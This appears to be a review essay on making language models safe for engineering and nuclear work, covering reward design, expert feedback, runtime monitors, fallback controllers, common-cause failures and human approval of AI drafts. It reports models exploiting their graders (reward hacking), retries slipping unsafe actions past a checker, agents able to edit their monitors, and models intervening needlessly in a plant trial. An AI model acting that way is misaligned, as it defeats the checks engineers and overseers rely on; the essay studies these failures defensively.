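With good records and simulators, developers can write checks for many engineering values, including strength margins, voltage limits, clearances and compatible parts. Checks are much less suited to decisions that standards leave open, such as how much production to give up for a small reduction in risk. Developers can assign a weight to that trade-off, but they cannot use a simulator to determine what the weight should be.

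A good check can also be used outside training, and that may be the better use. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework...*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a check while the model was working and sent each violation back for repair. Over 44 cases, compliance with design codes rose from 56.8% to 98.6%. Changing the language model made no detectable difference, so they attribute the improvement to the checker. If developers have a check that is good enough to train on, they can usually also run it on every answer. Training then mainly reduces the number of failed attempts. Its distinctive benefit should come from judgements that no program can check, which have to come from engineers.

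### Trials with engineers' judgements

Very few published studies appear to use engineers' preferences to train a model for these fields. In the closest example, *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration...*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to set the output and voltage of generators in two simulated power grids. Part of its reward came from the simulator, which measured cost and breaches of operating limits. The rest came from a language model, which periodically scored the network's decisions against requirements written in ordinary language. An expert reviewed those scores only when something looked wrong, such as repeated breaches or a good score for a bad outcome, and could then correct the score or revise the scoring guide.

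| Grid | Source of the reward | Limits breached | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 nodes | Simulator only | 7.41% | 577 |
| 30 nodes | With language model | 4.26% | 555 |
| 30 nodes | With language model and expert | 2.53% | 613 |
| 118 nodes | Simulator only | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| 118 nodes | With language model | 9.33% | 142,000 |
| 118 nodes | With language model and expert | 8.29% | 178,000 |

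Expert corrections reduced breaches on both grids. Compared with the language model's scores alone, they also raised costs by 10% on the smaller grid and 25% on the larger one. Tu and colleagues call this a limited sacrifice, but a grid's owner and customers might disagree. The evidence is also thin, because the tests covered ten simulated days with a single random seed and the researchers do not say how many experts took part. Most importantly, the experts' judgements trained a controller and not a language model, so the results don't show whether engineers can shape a language model's advice.

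DiagnosticSLM, the car-repair model from Kumar and colleagues, received preference training on general-purpose comparisons. This stage took 144 hours of processor time, more than either of the earlier stages, and raised the model's score on multiple-choice questions from 44.4% to 45.3%. The gain amounts to eight more correct answers out of 876, which could easily be chance. The questions test knowledge, so the score doesn't measure whether the model became more careful. For deployment, the team plans separate guardrails, including having the model abstain when its confidence is low.

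Work in other fields is at an earlier stage. *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a small model that learned nuclear vocabulary but wrote with limited coherence, and leaves even basic instruction training to future work. In process control, *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024) uses feedback to train a model to write controller code, not to decide when to stop a plant.

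### When safety, accuracy and helpfulness conflict

Developers of general-purpose models have gone much further. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains in detail how the company trained Beam, an open-weight model, to handle conflicts between values. Safety and the model's identity as an AI assistant come first, and no instruction should override them. Accuracy and following instructions come second. Helpfulness is a default that applies when nothing else takes priority.

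In practice, Beam did not always follow the ranking. It declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests but complied with the rest, roughly one in nine, even though safety was supposed to have no exceptions. It complied with 81.5% of harmless requests.

The ranking would also need changing for a plant. Reflection AI's safety tests cover dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and harm to children. Wrong advice about a bearing would presumably count as a failure of accuracy, which is in the second tier, but an engineer would put it in the first. A company that specialises a general model may therefore inherit an order of priorities that is sensible in general but ranks the company's own hazards too low.

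Beam's training for factual questions shows how a reward can set the level of caution. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0.5 and a wrong answer earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p on average, so it pays to answer only when p is above 50%. More generally, if declining earns a and a wrong answer earns w, answering pays when

p > (a − w)/(1 − w).

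A 50% threshold is far too low for advice on whether a vessel can hold its pressure, though it may suit trivia. To require 99% confidence, developers could leave the reward for declining at 0.5 and deduct 49 points for a wrong answer, since (0.5 + 49)/(1 + 49) = 0.99. But the model would then decline much more often, and a technician who keeps getting no answer may stop asking.

Reflection AI found that this training reduced confident errors while leaving accuracy roughly stable on questions the model could already answer. The training taught the model no new facts. When the model reasoned for longer, it sometimes gave wrong answers to test questions that it declined after brief reasoning. This happened with 41% of those questions before the training and 12% afterwards.

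### Scarce experts, divided experts and confident prose

Critics raise three practical objections, and the first is that experts' time is too scarce. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested a way to use less of it. They trained a model against a reward model, collected new expert feedback on its latest answers, updated the reward model and continued training. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 writing research plans, this method achieved the full gain from direct expert scoring with a tenth of the expert judgements. With Qwen3-8B writing short stories, it achieved about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer judgements.

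Direct scoring used up to about 100,000 judgements, so a tenth of that is still around 10,000. At ten minutes each, these would take one engineer about 1,700 hours, or roughly a working year. A large manufacturer could afford this, but a single plant probably could not. Ye and Benton also found that reward models were much easier to exploit when they learned from scores alone, without the expert's written reasons. Engineers would therefore need to explain their judgements, which takes longer than just giving a score.

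However, the "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, Claude Opus, which applied one grading prompt throughout, without fatigue or interruption. Neither task involved engineering. The study shows that the method can reduce the number of judgements needed from a fairly consistent judge, but how well it works with a group of engineers is still unknown.

The second objection is that engineers are unlikely to be that consistent with one another. Suppose 60% of them prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. The reward model fits this with a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, just as it would if every engineer found A slightly better. If the main model originally gave both answers equally often and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by about 58. The model then gives A 98% of the time, and its answers don't show that the engineers disagreed.

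Reflection AI had five people rate each pair of answers and averaged the three who agreed most. This is a reasonable way to remove careless ratings of ordinary conversation, but it could be dangerous in safety work, because a dissenter may be the only person who noticed the hazard. It would be safer to discuss any case that draws a specific safety objection, and to record the answer as disputed if the engineers still disagree. This takes more of the experts' time, so it makes the first problem worse.

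The third objection is that raters may reward confident prose over sound advice. A similar problem occurred with automated graders during Beam's training. An earlier reward gave extra credit for being confidently right, but the grader judged confidence from wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Another grader scored longer answers higher, so the developers added a length penalty. In one early run, quality rose and then collapsed as the model exploited its reward model.

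These graders were language models, but the developers had calibrated the one that judged conversation to human ratings, and a busy engineer may be just as easy to impress. "The bearing is sound" reads better than "the bearing is probably sound, but the last two readings disagree", even when only the second is true. Reflection AI's main defence was to collect fresh human ratings of the latest model's answers every two weeks. Those ratings can reveal that a model has learned to get high scores from its grader without giving better answers, unless the same answers also impress the human raters. To catch a model that impresses both, developers need cases in which someone later opened the machine and found out what was wrong, and they need to keep those cases out of training.

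## Building safeguards around a model that is not trusted

Many safety engineers would rather not depend on a model having learned good judgement. They argue that safety depends on the whole system, which includes the machine, its protective equipment, the software and the people around it. In their view, this system should stay safe even when the model is wrong. For example, a boiler's relief valve opens at its set pressure whether the fuel valve stayed open because of a broken sensor, a careless operator or a badly trained model.

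Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call aligning opaque models "an intractable problem" and urge engineers to stop trying. They argue that a language model has a huge number of rare defects, so further training will always leave some. They propose checking the model from outside instead, with enough layers that no single failure can cause an accident.

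In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, a paper for the nuclear risk conference PSAM 18, Bye (2026) asks whether AI can "be used safely even if the AI itself is not safe". He thinks this may be possible if engineers confine the model to known inputs and outputs, and if the safety claim rests on conventional back-up systems. He notes that AI developers may be pleased with 94% correct answers, but nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. Training is unlikely to close a gap that large. He still wants human oversight of any AI in the control loop.

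Bye credits the question to *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025), which illustrates it with a car. AI can run the adaptive cruise control if a separate system, built on radar and simple rules, prevents collisions. When the AI misjudges a gap, the collision system brakes. Frequent braking would be a nuisance, but it is a reliability problem, and engineers can accept much weaker evidence about reliability than about safety.

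### Falling back to a proven controller

The classic design is Simplex, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies to systems that learn. An advanced controller runs the machine while a monitor tracks the machine's state. When the state nears the edge of the safe region, the monitor switches to a simple controller that engineers have already verified. The simple controller may be slow or wasteful, because it only has to keep the machine safe.

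Suppose a model controls the fuel to a boiler rated at 10 bar. At worst, the pressure rises by 0.1 bar per second, and the fallback needs four seconds to cut the fuel and stop the rise. The monitor must therefore switch to the fallback by 9.6 bar. If it reads the pressure only every two seconds, it must switch at 9.4 bar, because the pressure can rise by 0.2 bar between readings.

When a plant already has an independent shutdown system, Winther and Fredriksen use the monitor and the old control logic mainly to avoid needless shutdowns. Without such a system, engineers have to prove three things:

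- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control in time.
- The old logic can then keep the plant safe.
- Neither the model nor the monitor can make the old logic fail.

This approach suits slow processes better than fast ones. A monitor that checks the model's outputs rather than the state of the plant will discard any output it cannot recognise as acceptable, including one that is better than the conventional choice.

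In principle, a plant could replace the model without repeating the safety argument, because the argument concerns only the safeguards. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show that a common way of checking breaks this promise. Suppose a checker wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions, and the model tries again after each rejection. If the model proposes ten unsafe actions and the checker's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

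1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%.

After 50 tries it is 92%. The model doesn't have to be looking for a gap in the checker, since retrying is enough.

Their remedy is for the gate to work out the whole set of safe actions from its own measurements, without relying on anything the model supplies. It then carries out a proposal only if it belongs to that set, and otherwise engages the fallback. An unsafe proposal can get through only if the set itself contains an unsafe action, however many times the model tries. Over a whole run, the chance of breaking the safety conditions is at most

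α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η,

where α_t limits the chance that the set contains an unsafe action at step t, and η is the chance that the engineers' proof for the fallback does not hold. If each α is one in a million, 1,000 decisions add at most 0.1%.

The proof also requires that the model has no other route to the equipment. If an agent can edit its monitor's settings, as the OpenAI agents described earlier could, this condition is not met and the guarantee no longer holds.

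### Limiting what the model may do

Software that approves or blocks a model's actions has less to check if the model can operate only a few controls. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, 2026) tested this kind of restriction on a simulated chemical plant. The models could adjust nine targets, such as reactor pressure, within fixed bounds. They could also switch on ready-made control loops, run one of four approved procedures, order a shutdown or do nothing. They could not move a valve directly. Software checked the size and timing of each proposal and, for new targets and control loops, simulated the plant's next six hours.

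Three of the 156 runs ended in an automatic shutdown, although every move the plant carried out had passed the checks. The software checked each move separately over a six-hour period, but the combined effect of several moves took 10 to 22 hours to leave a vessel too full or too empty. The plant's own shutdown system then stopped it, so on Winther and Fredriksen's view these were failures of reliability.

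The models also intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where the right response was to leave the plant alone, usually without serious consequences. A rule against unsafe actions does not stop unnecessary ones, so Alhazmi recommends a separate gate that blocks any intervention while the plant is forecast to stay within its limits.

The trial provides little evidence of how much the checks contributed, because the main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, still avoided a shutdown in all 39 runs in which Alhazmi switched them off. Full conventional control also avoided every shutdown and produced more. The model's advantage was in diagnosis, where its final answer gave the right cause in 67% of runs, compared with 8% for a set of alarm rules. That is a better reason to use the model as an adviser than to give it control.

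Even a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad recommendation. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies a loss of cooling in a reactor, then recommends a step that relies on a suspect flow reading or exceeds its authority. The framework therefore judges the proposed action separately from the diagnosis and requires it to pass every safety check. A high score elsewhere cannot make up for a failed check. Holding, asking for verification and passing the decision to someone else count as valid actions. A model's authority can shrink during an emergency, but the model cannot expand it by arguing that the situation requires more. The framework is for testing models offline and so far covers only two small process units.

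### Checking what the model writes

Most specialised models produce advice, which is harder to limit than a pressure setting. *SafeLLM* (Walker, Aslansefat and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to limit such advice, proposes an assistant for maintaining offshore wind turbines. The assistant would recommend repairs based on sequences of alarms, and two monitors would check its output.

One monitor compares each sentence the model writes with a dictionary of unsafe statements, such as a claim that a job needs no fall protection. It converts the sentences into lists of numbers, measures how close they are, and alerts the maintenance manager if a sentence is too close to an unsafe one. The other monitor asks the model the same question several times and flags any answer that differs markedly from the rest, on the theory that invented answers vary more than well-founded ones. This method cannot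 detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

Walker and colleagues had real records from a wind farm, but entries such as "Work in A4" were too cryptic to use. So they had ChatGPT-4 write safe and unsafe sentences on ten topics, and treated its labels as correct. A standard similarity measure classified between 62.5% and 92.5% of the sentences correctly, depending on the topic. Their new measure did worse on seven of the ten topics. They chose the best threshold for each topic using the same sentences they tested on, so the monitor would probably do worse on new ones.

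A more basic difficulty with using similarity is that "Isolate the power, then open the cabinet" and "Open the cabinet, then isolate the power" contain the same words, but following the second could kill someone. Walker and colleagues' results, which they call preliminary, show only that the idea was worth pursuing.

A more precise safeguard is a source check, in which software splits an answer into separate claims, finds the passage cited for each, and blocks any claim whose passage is missing or gives a different value. If the manual gives a bolt's tightening torque as 80 newton-metres and the model writes 180, the check will catch the error. It will miss an outdated value quoted correctly from last year's manual, and it has little to compare the advice with when that advice is a judgement that no manual contains.

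### Requiring a second diagnosis

Another safeguard is to act on a language model's diagnosis only when a conventional diagnostic model independently reaches the same one. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) combines the two kinds of model but sometimes lets the language model overrule the conventional one. A simple probabilistic model first makes a diagnosis from vibration statistics. A language model then receives that diagnosis, the statistics and several charts. If the two models agree and at least one is confident enough, the system reports their diagnosis. If they disagree, the system uses the language model's diagnosis when its confidence is high enough and exceeds the other model's by a set margin. Otherwise the system gives no diagnosis and refers the case to a person.

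On simulated data, accuracy rose from 67.1% for the probabilistic model alone to 95.7% for the combination. Requiring agreement would have given up much of that gain, because the two could have agreed on a correct answer in at most the 67.1% of cases that the probabilistic model got right. People would have had to handle most of the rest.

Wu's arrangement is more accurate, but it allows a confident hallucination to overturn a correct conventional diagnosis. Agreement between the two diagnoses is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the language model has seen the conventional diagnosis before giving its own. The arrangement may well be better for choosing which pump to look at first, but a plant deciding whether to cancel an inspection would do better to keep the two diagnoses separate and require both to find the machine sound.

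### Applying hazard analysis to the tool itself

Engineers also use language models to help with hazard analysis, where an omission can affect the design of every other safeguard. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in how people and machines control a system, including those that arise when every part works as designed. The analyst lists the losses to prevent, the hazards that could cause them, and every controller and its actions. Each action can be unsafe in four ways: the controller omits it, takes it when it is dangerous, takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For a boiler's fuel cut-off, the entries include failing to close the valve and closing it late. The analyst then turns each dangerous entry into a constraint, such as a maximum closing time.

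This work is slow, so automating it is attractive. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, point out that researchers were applying language-model tools to brakes and infusion pumps without examining the tools themselves, even though the tools can invent a safety standard or write a constraint too vague to test. They built a tool that performs STPA and then used STPA to analyse it. The controllers in this analysis included the language model, the software checks and the engineer on duty. The hazards included an unrecorded change of model between runs, a report emailed with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

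The outcome was a set of written rules. Its 21 tool principles govern the content of an analysis. For example, the model must consider all four types of unsafe action, must not invent standards, and must write constraints that someone can measure. Eight governance principles cover the machinery around the model:

- logging every call to the model
- recording the settings of each run
- recording the exact model version
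- storing as little sensitive text as possible
- recording which rules were in force
- comparing different models' findings by meaning and not by exact wording
- running checks before export
- treating outside documents as data and never as instructions

Ordinary software enforces the structure. If a system has five controllers with three actions each, the software creates four entries for each action, 60 in total, and the model must fill in each one or explain why it does not apply. The software then runs eight checks for faults such as vague wording, unverified standards and missing statements of confidence. The tool blocks PDF and email output while any error remains. The engineer can still open the working draft to fix it, or override the block by giving a written reason, which the tool records.

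To test the principles, Tetteh and colleagues wrote 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented standards, skipped categories and overconfident verdicts. They ran each request three times under five sets of rules and graded the answers from 0 (unsafe) to 2 (fully safe). The mean score rose from 1.03 with no rules to 1.85 with the 21 tool principles, and the share of fully safe answers rose from 10% to 80%. A generic preamble about being helpful, harmless and honest scored only 1.05. Adding the governance principles made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because single questions do not test logging or export.

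The result suggests that a plant should write rules about its own work rather than rely on general good intentions. However, the researchers wrote the principles, the requests and the marking scheme, and the requests test for much the same faults that the principles forbid. A model told to flag every standard for verification will naturally do well on a test for invented standards. The scores don't show whether it finds more of the important hazards.

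Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool itself and measured how many of the principles appeared in the analysis. Two strong models together covered 18 of the 21 tool principles and all eight governance principles, while a weaker pair covered 12 and three. They conclude that the principles follow from the tool's design. But the models had the principles in their instructions, and most of the governance principles are explicit instructions to raise the relevant hazard. A run with no rules is better evidence for their conclusion, because the weaker pair still covered six of the eight governance principles.

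That run also contradicted an earlier finding. In an exploratory trial, coverage of the eight governance principles had risen as the rules became stronger, reaching all eight only with the full set of rules. When the researchers repeated the trial with fixed settings, the rise disappeared, and three principles were covered with the full set. Further repeats showed that much of the variation was noise. The researchers report that the finding did not replicate, and they no longer use coverage to measure how well the rules work.

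Part of the problem is that the software counted a principle as covered if certain words appeared in the analysis. It wrongly found one of the governance principles in an analysis of a car's braking system because the text mentioned reporting failures before a release. It can also miss a principle that is paraphrased, and longer texts contain more words for it to match. When the researchers expanded their description of the same tool from 66 words to 490, without adding any components, coverage rose from four governance principles to eight. A language model acting as a second judge agreed with the software only moderately (a kappa of 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). No practising safety engineers have scored the analyses independently.

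The checks that block export can also pass a constraint that is wrong. For example, a constraint that the fuel valve must close within 200 milliseconds is specific and testable, so it can pass even if the boiler needs the valve to close within 50 milliseconds.

### Errors with a common cause

Layers of protection multiply their benefits only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a model errs in 2% of cases and a checker catches 90% of the errors. The share of cases with an undetected error is

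2% × 0.1 = 0.2%.

Now suppose a tenth of the errors have a cause that also blinds the checker, such as an out-of-date manual that both rely on. Those errors make up 0.2% of cases, and all of them get through. The checker still catches 90% of the remaining errors, which make up 1.8% of cases, so the total is

0.2% + (1.8% × 0.1) = 0.38%.

A company that asks 50,000 questions a year would then have 190 undetected errors instead of 100. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because one cause makes several safeguards fail at once.

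A second checker makes the difference starker. If it also catches 90% of errors, independently of the first, only 0.02% of cases should contain an undetected error. But if both checkers rely on the old manual and miss the errors it causes, the figure is 0.218%, about eleven times as high. Even checkers that caught every other error would leave 0.2%. A trial may not reveal this if engineers measure the checker by planting mistakes in good answers, because none of the planted mistakes will come from the outdated manual.

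The one-tenth share is invented, but evidence from general models gives little reason to expect the real share to be small. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question on one leaderboard incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of these matches would occur by chance, because the questions were largely multiple choice. The errors of larger and more accurate models were also more closely correlated.

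Using models from different developers helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared 15 open models and found that pairing different model families lowered the correlation between their errors, from 0.36 to 0.26 in one comparison, but the pairs still had a shared blind spot.

Conventional software has the same problem. In nuclear control systems, according to *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. But different designs can still be based on the same mistaken idea of what the system should do. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) explains that if a program and its tests are based on the same misunderstanding, the tests will confirm it. Having a separate AI agent do the testing helps only if that agent does not pick up the misunderstanding,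 for instance by reading the first agent's explanation.

The most useful way for a checker to differ from the model is therefore often to use different evidence. A checker that reads a separate pressure sensor is more independent than another language model reading the same report. In Alhazmi's chemical plant trial, the model and the checker used the same simulator. This did no harm because the simulator reproduced the plant exactly, but a real plant's simulator would have errors that affected both. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some outputs are too complex for conventional software to check and that the checker may itself need AI. They want such a checker to be different from the model and demonstrably more reliable, which brings back some of the difficulty they hoped to avoid.

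### Hazards that no checker looks for

People who favour training the model object that a gate checks only what someone has specified, so it will pass the advice to leave the noisy bearing for six weeks if no reading exceeds its limit. The safety engineer can tighten the limit, but then the gate will also stop many machines that could safely have kept running.

A checker also needs to be able to observe the hazard. Wan and colleagues prove a general limit for two states of a machine that call for different decisions:

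a + b + d ≥ 1.

If engineers will accept a 0.001 risk that the gate approves something unsafe and a 0.1 chance that it blocks a useful action, its observations must distinguish safe from unsafe states with a score of at least 0.899, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). A gate that cannot tell the states apart at all can be safe or useful, but not both. A better language model would not change this, but another sensor might.

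A missing recommendation is harder to catch than a bad one. Suppose a model's maintenance plan lists three sensible jobs but leaves out the relief valve. A reviewer checking each line would find nothing wrong, and a gate would have no forbidden action to block. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested how well models detect different errors in written reasoning, and omissions were the hardest for all of them, as they were for human readers. To notice an omission, a reader has to know what should have been there, whereas a contradiction or an invented fact appears in the text.

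Tetteh and colleagues' fixed entries are a partial answer, because an empty entry is easy to detect. In their tool, however, the model proposes the list of controllers, so any controller it overlooks gets no entries. A plant could avoid this by generating the entries from its equipment register and requiring a decision, with a reason, for every item. The model might still write "no action needed" for a failing valve, but somebody could see that decision and the reason given for it.

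Independent protection is a convincing safeguard against unnoticed omissions when the model controls a process and the protective equipment is separate. If the model omits a pump, the pump's temperature switch should still stop the pump. Independent protection is much less convincing in maintenance, because the model's advice may concern the protective equipment itself. Bye warns that maintenance can introduce hidden failures that matter only later, when the plant is running. Winther and Fredriksen require that the model cannot make the fallback fail. If a plant postpones testing its relief valves on a model's advice, this requirement no longer holds, even though the model has no connection to the valves. To preserve it, the plant would have to keep testing its safety functions on a schedule that the model cannot change.

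## Requiring an engineer's approval or excluding the model from safety decisions

A fixed schedule can keep a model from influencing relief-valve tests, but someone still has to decide whether a noisy pump can run for another six weeks and what a safety report should claim about it. Many people in the nuclear industry would let a model search for information and draft documents for such decisions, provided that a qualified engineer makes the decisions and is accountable for the result. Others would exclude language models from safety decisions, and a few would also exclude them from drafting. Both groups want an engineer to sign off, but they disagree about whether preparing a decision is part of making it.

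### Letting the model search while an engineer decides

Requiring an engineer's approval has several advantages. Nobody has to prove that the model is safe. The engineer can consider facts the model lacks, such as a smell of hot oil near a pump. Plants already have procedures for approving the work of contractors and junior staff, and if something goes wrong, an investigator can question the person who had the authority to refuse.

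Staff at nuclear plants also have to do an unusual amount of searching through documents. Katya Le Blanc of Idaho National Laboratory attributes a substantial part of the high cost of running a plant to its procedures, drawings and regulatory documents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Article considers incorporation of AI into nuclear power plant operations* (2025). An engineer who finds a cracked valve seat may need a report that another plant filed thirty years ago under a different name for the part.

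The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) is a tool for this kind of search. Atomic Canyon, a Californian start-up, launched it in August 2026. Three US industry bodies, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the Electric Power Research Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, had chosen the company through a competition and worked with it, as Axios reported in *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool*.

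The search uses the FERMI family of models. Atomic Canyon trained them on more than 53 million pages from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). The company used the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the training. The specialised part of NIVA is therefore mainly its retrieval.

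NIVA launched with two assistants. One answers questions in plain language, using the regulator's guides, industry guidance and technical reports. The other finds accounts of past plant events and lets the user ask about them. The system also draws on non-public records, such as corrective procedures for equipment. Each answer includes citations that staff can check, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

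Plants tried the assistants for six months before the launch. The early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors at 12 plants. NIVA is now open to every US commercial plant that belongs to the industry bodies. None of these reports includes an error rate for the trial or figures on how often staff opened the records that an answer cited. Nuclear Engineering International reports that earlier work at Diablo Canyon, a plant in California, proved the models could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no test results.

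Diablo Canyon was the first US nuclear plant to use generative AI, according to ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. The plant used it to help comply with regulations, and The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) reported that some lawmakers already wanted more guardrails for whatever came next. In October 2026, IEEE Spectrum reported that companies had offered AI to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and that most had accepted (quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI*, 2026). That count covers AI in general, including products from Nuclearn, another start-up, which has more than 65 US partners, so it doesn't show how many reactors use NIVA.

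IEEE Spectrum wrote that the NIVA and Nuclearn models "report to humans and don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, expects people to keep making the operating decisions for a very long time, according to *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入AI* (2026), published by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Xingang Zhao, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tennessee, told the Washington Examiner in *Nuclear is being deployed to support AI* that AI should support human control and decisions, not replace them. Energiforsk's *On-premise AI solutions for Nordic nuclear applications* (2025) similarly proposes using language models to search, analyse and summarise documents.

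### A licence chapter in about a day

The US Department of Energy has tried using AI to draft documents rather than only search them. In April 2026 it announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had written chapter 5 of a licence application for a gas-cooled reactor. The 208-page chapter took about a day. The department estimated that a team would normally need four to six weeks (Nuclear News, *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026).

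Gordian built on a lot of human work. Experts had already written its main inputs, which were safety analyses for the reactor design, the Idaho laboratory site and a related test programme. Experts also gave it instructions for each step, including which regulations a section must address, what the section must contain and how to check its own output. The tool uses retrieval and cites its sources.

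A subject-matter expert who reviewed the chapter found it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version. A first version is useful, but this is one person's overall impression, reported by the department that ran the project, with no count of errors. The reactor is also a generic design. The department planned to try approved safety documents from real facilities in a later phase.

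The department's spokesperson acknowledged that the tool needed to get better at telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a boiler normally runs at between 7 and 8 bar and must never exceed 10. A draft that gives 10 bar as the top of the normal range leaves no safety margin. A source check like the one described earlier would miss this error, because the figure is real and the citation leads to the right document, so the reviewer has to know that 10 bar is a safety limit.

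The department also reports that Gordian helped by flagging information that was missing from its sources or inconsistent between them while it drafted. The spokesperson suggested that such problems might otherwise survive several rounds of human review. This is plausible, since a person who reads three long reports over a month can easily forget a value from the first. But the department does not say how many problems the tool found or missed.

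In future the department wants AI to write the drafts and experts to spend their time refining and reviewing them.

### What engineers take on when they approve

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2006 safety principles place the prime responsibility for safety on the organisation licensed to run a facility. The organisation cannot delegate that responsibility, so no contract can transfer it to a software company. The agency has nevertheless encouraged AI tools that inform safety decisions. In 2025, it gave an innovation award to a program that forecasts thermal limits in boiling water reactors, according to Nuclear News' *White House to consolidate data and research under AI-driven Genesis Mission*.

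Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. High-risk uses include safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

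The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as electricity supply, and until 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

Professional bodies hold individual engineers responsible for the documents they sign. Under the code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers, members may sign only plans or documents prepared under their direction and control. A junior engineer's draft can satisfy this rule, because the senior engineer set the task, knows how the junior works and can ask why a number is there. An engineer can also set a model a task and question it, but the model's explanation may not describe how it produced the text, so that explanation is weaker evidence than a colleague's would be.

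US nuclear regulations require somebody other than the original designer to verify a safety-related design. If a model drafts a calculation and one engineer approves it, that engineer could count as either the designer or the checker. A designer would still need a second engineer to check the work, while treating the engineer as the checker would mean that no accountable person did the original work. The sensible reading is that the plant needs two people, one to take over the draft as their own and another to check it independently. This still saves some time, because a conventional document also needs an author and a checker, but only if the engineer who takes over the draft does more than read it.

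### The cyber agencies' warning

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) comes closest to an official rule excluding AI from safety decisions. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with Australia's cyber security centre and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. It covers operational technology, meaning the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. In these settings, the agencies write, AI "such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can mislead the people making them with plausible but false information.

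The warning applies only to making decisions about physical safety, which is what "safety" always means in the guidance. It does not concern offensive content or data protection. Elsewhere, the agencies accept AI systems that give operators recommendations, as long as people consider them through the plant's existing procedures for approving changes. They advise plants to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice. The guidance is voluntary, and a plant could follow it while using NIVA, or even Gordian.

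CISA and its partners warn that keeping a human in the loop may not be enough, because operators who rely too heavily on AI may miss whatever the AI misses and may lose the skills to run the equipment without it. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

It is difficult to decide what counts as a safety decision, and the agencies' own worked example shows how easily one can be overlooked. In the example, an imaginary company wants AI to predict failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk listed for the project is that the company might replace equipment too early. A missed failure, which could be much more dangerous, is covered only indirectly, by a requirement for reliable detection. The measures of success are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement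 in equipment effectiveness.

A tool that recommended too little maintenance could meet the cost target for years. If the company classifies the tool's recommendations as maintenance rather than safety, the warning about safety decisions will never apply to them.

### Licensing as a way of understanding a plant

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) object to using language models to draft nuclear licensing documents. AI companies have called licensing the biggest bottleneck for new nuclear projects and offered language models to write the documents faster. Guerra and Khlaaf reply that this mistakes the purpose of licensing, which is to ensure that the people responsible for a plant's risks understand and control them, from the choice of site to decommissioning, and that the documents are a means to that end. British regulators explicitly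 require operators to demonstrate an effective understanding of a site's hazards through systematic assessment.

Drafting a safety case can help an engineer understand the system. For example, an engineer writing a boiler's safety case has to state how quickly the fuel cut-off works. While looking for the figure, the engineer discovers that the only measurement dates from when the valve was new, wonders how a worn valve would behave, and arranges a test. A model given the same task finds "four seconds" in the old report and cites it correctly. The two documents might contain the same number, but only the engineer's drafting led to a test of the valve.

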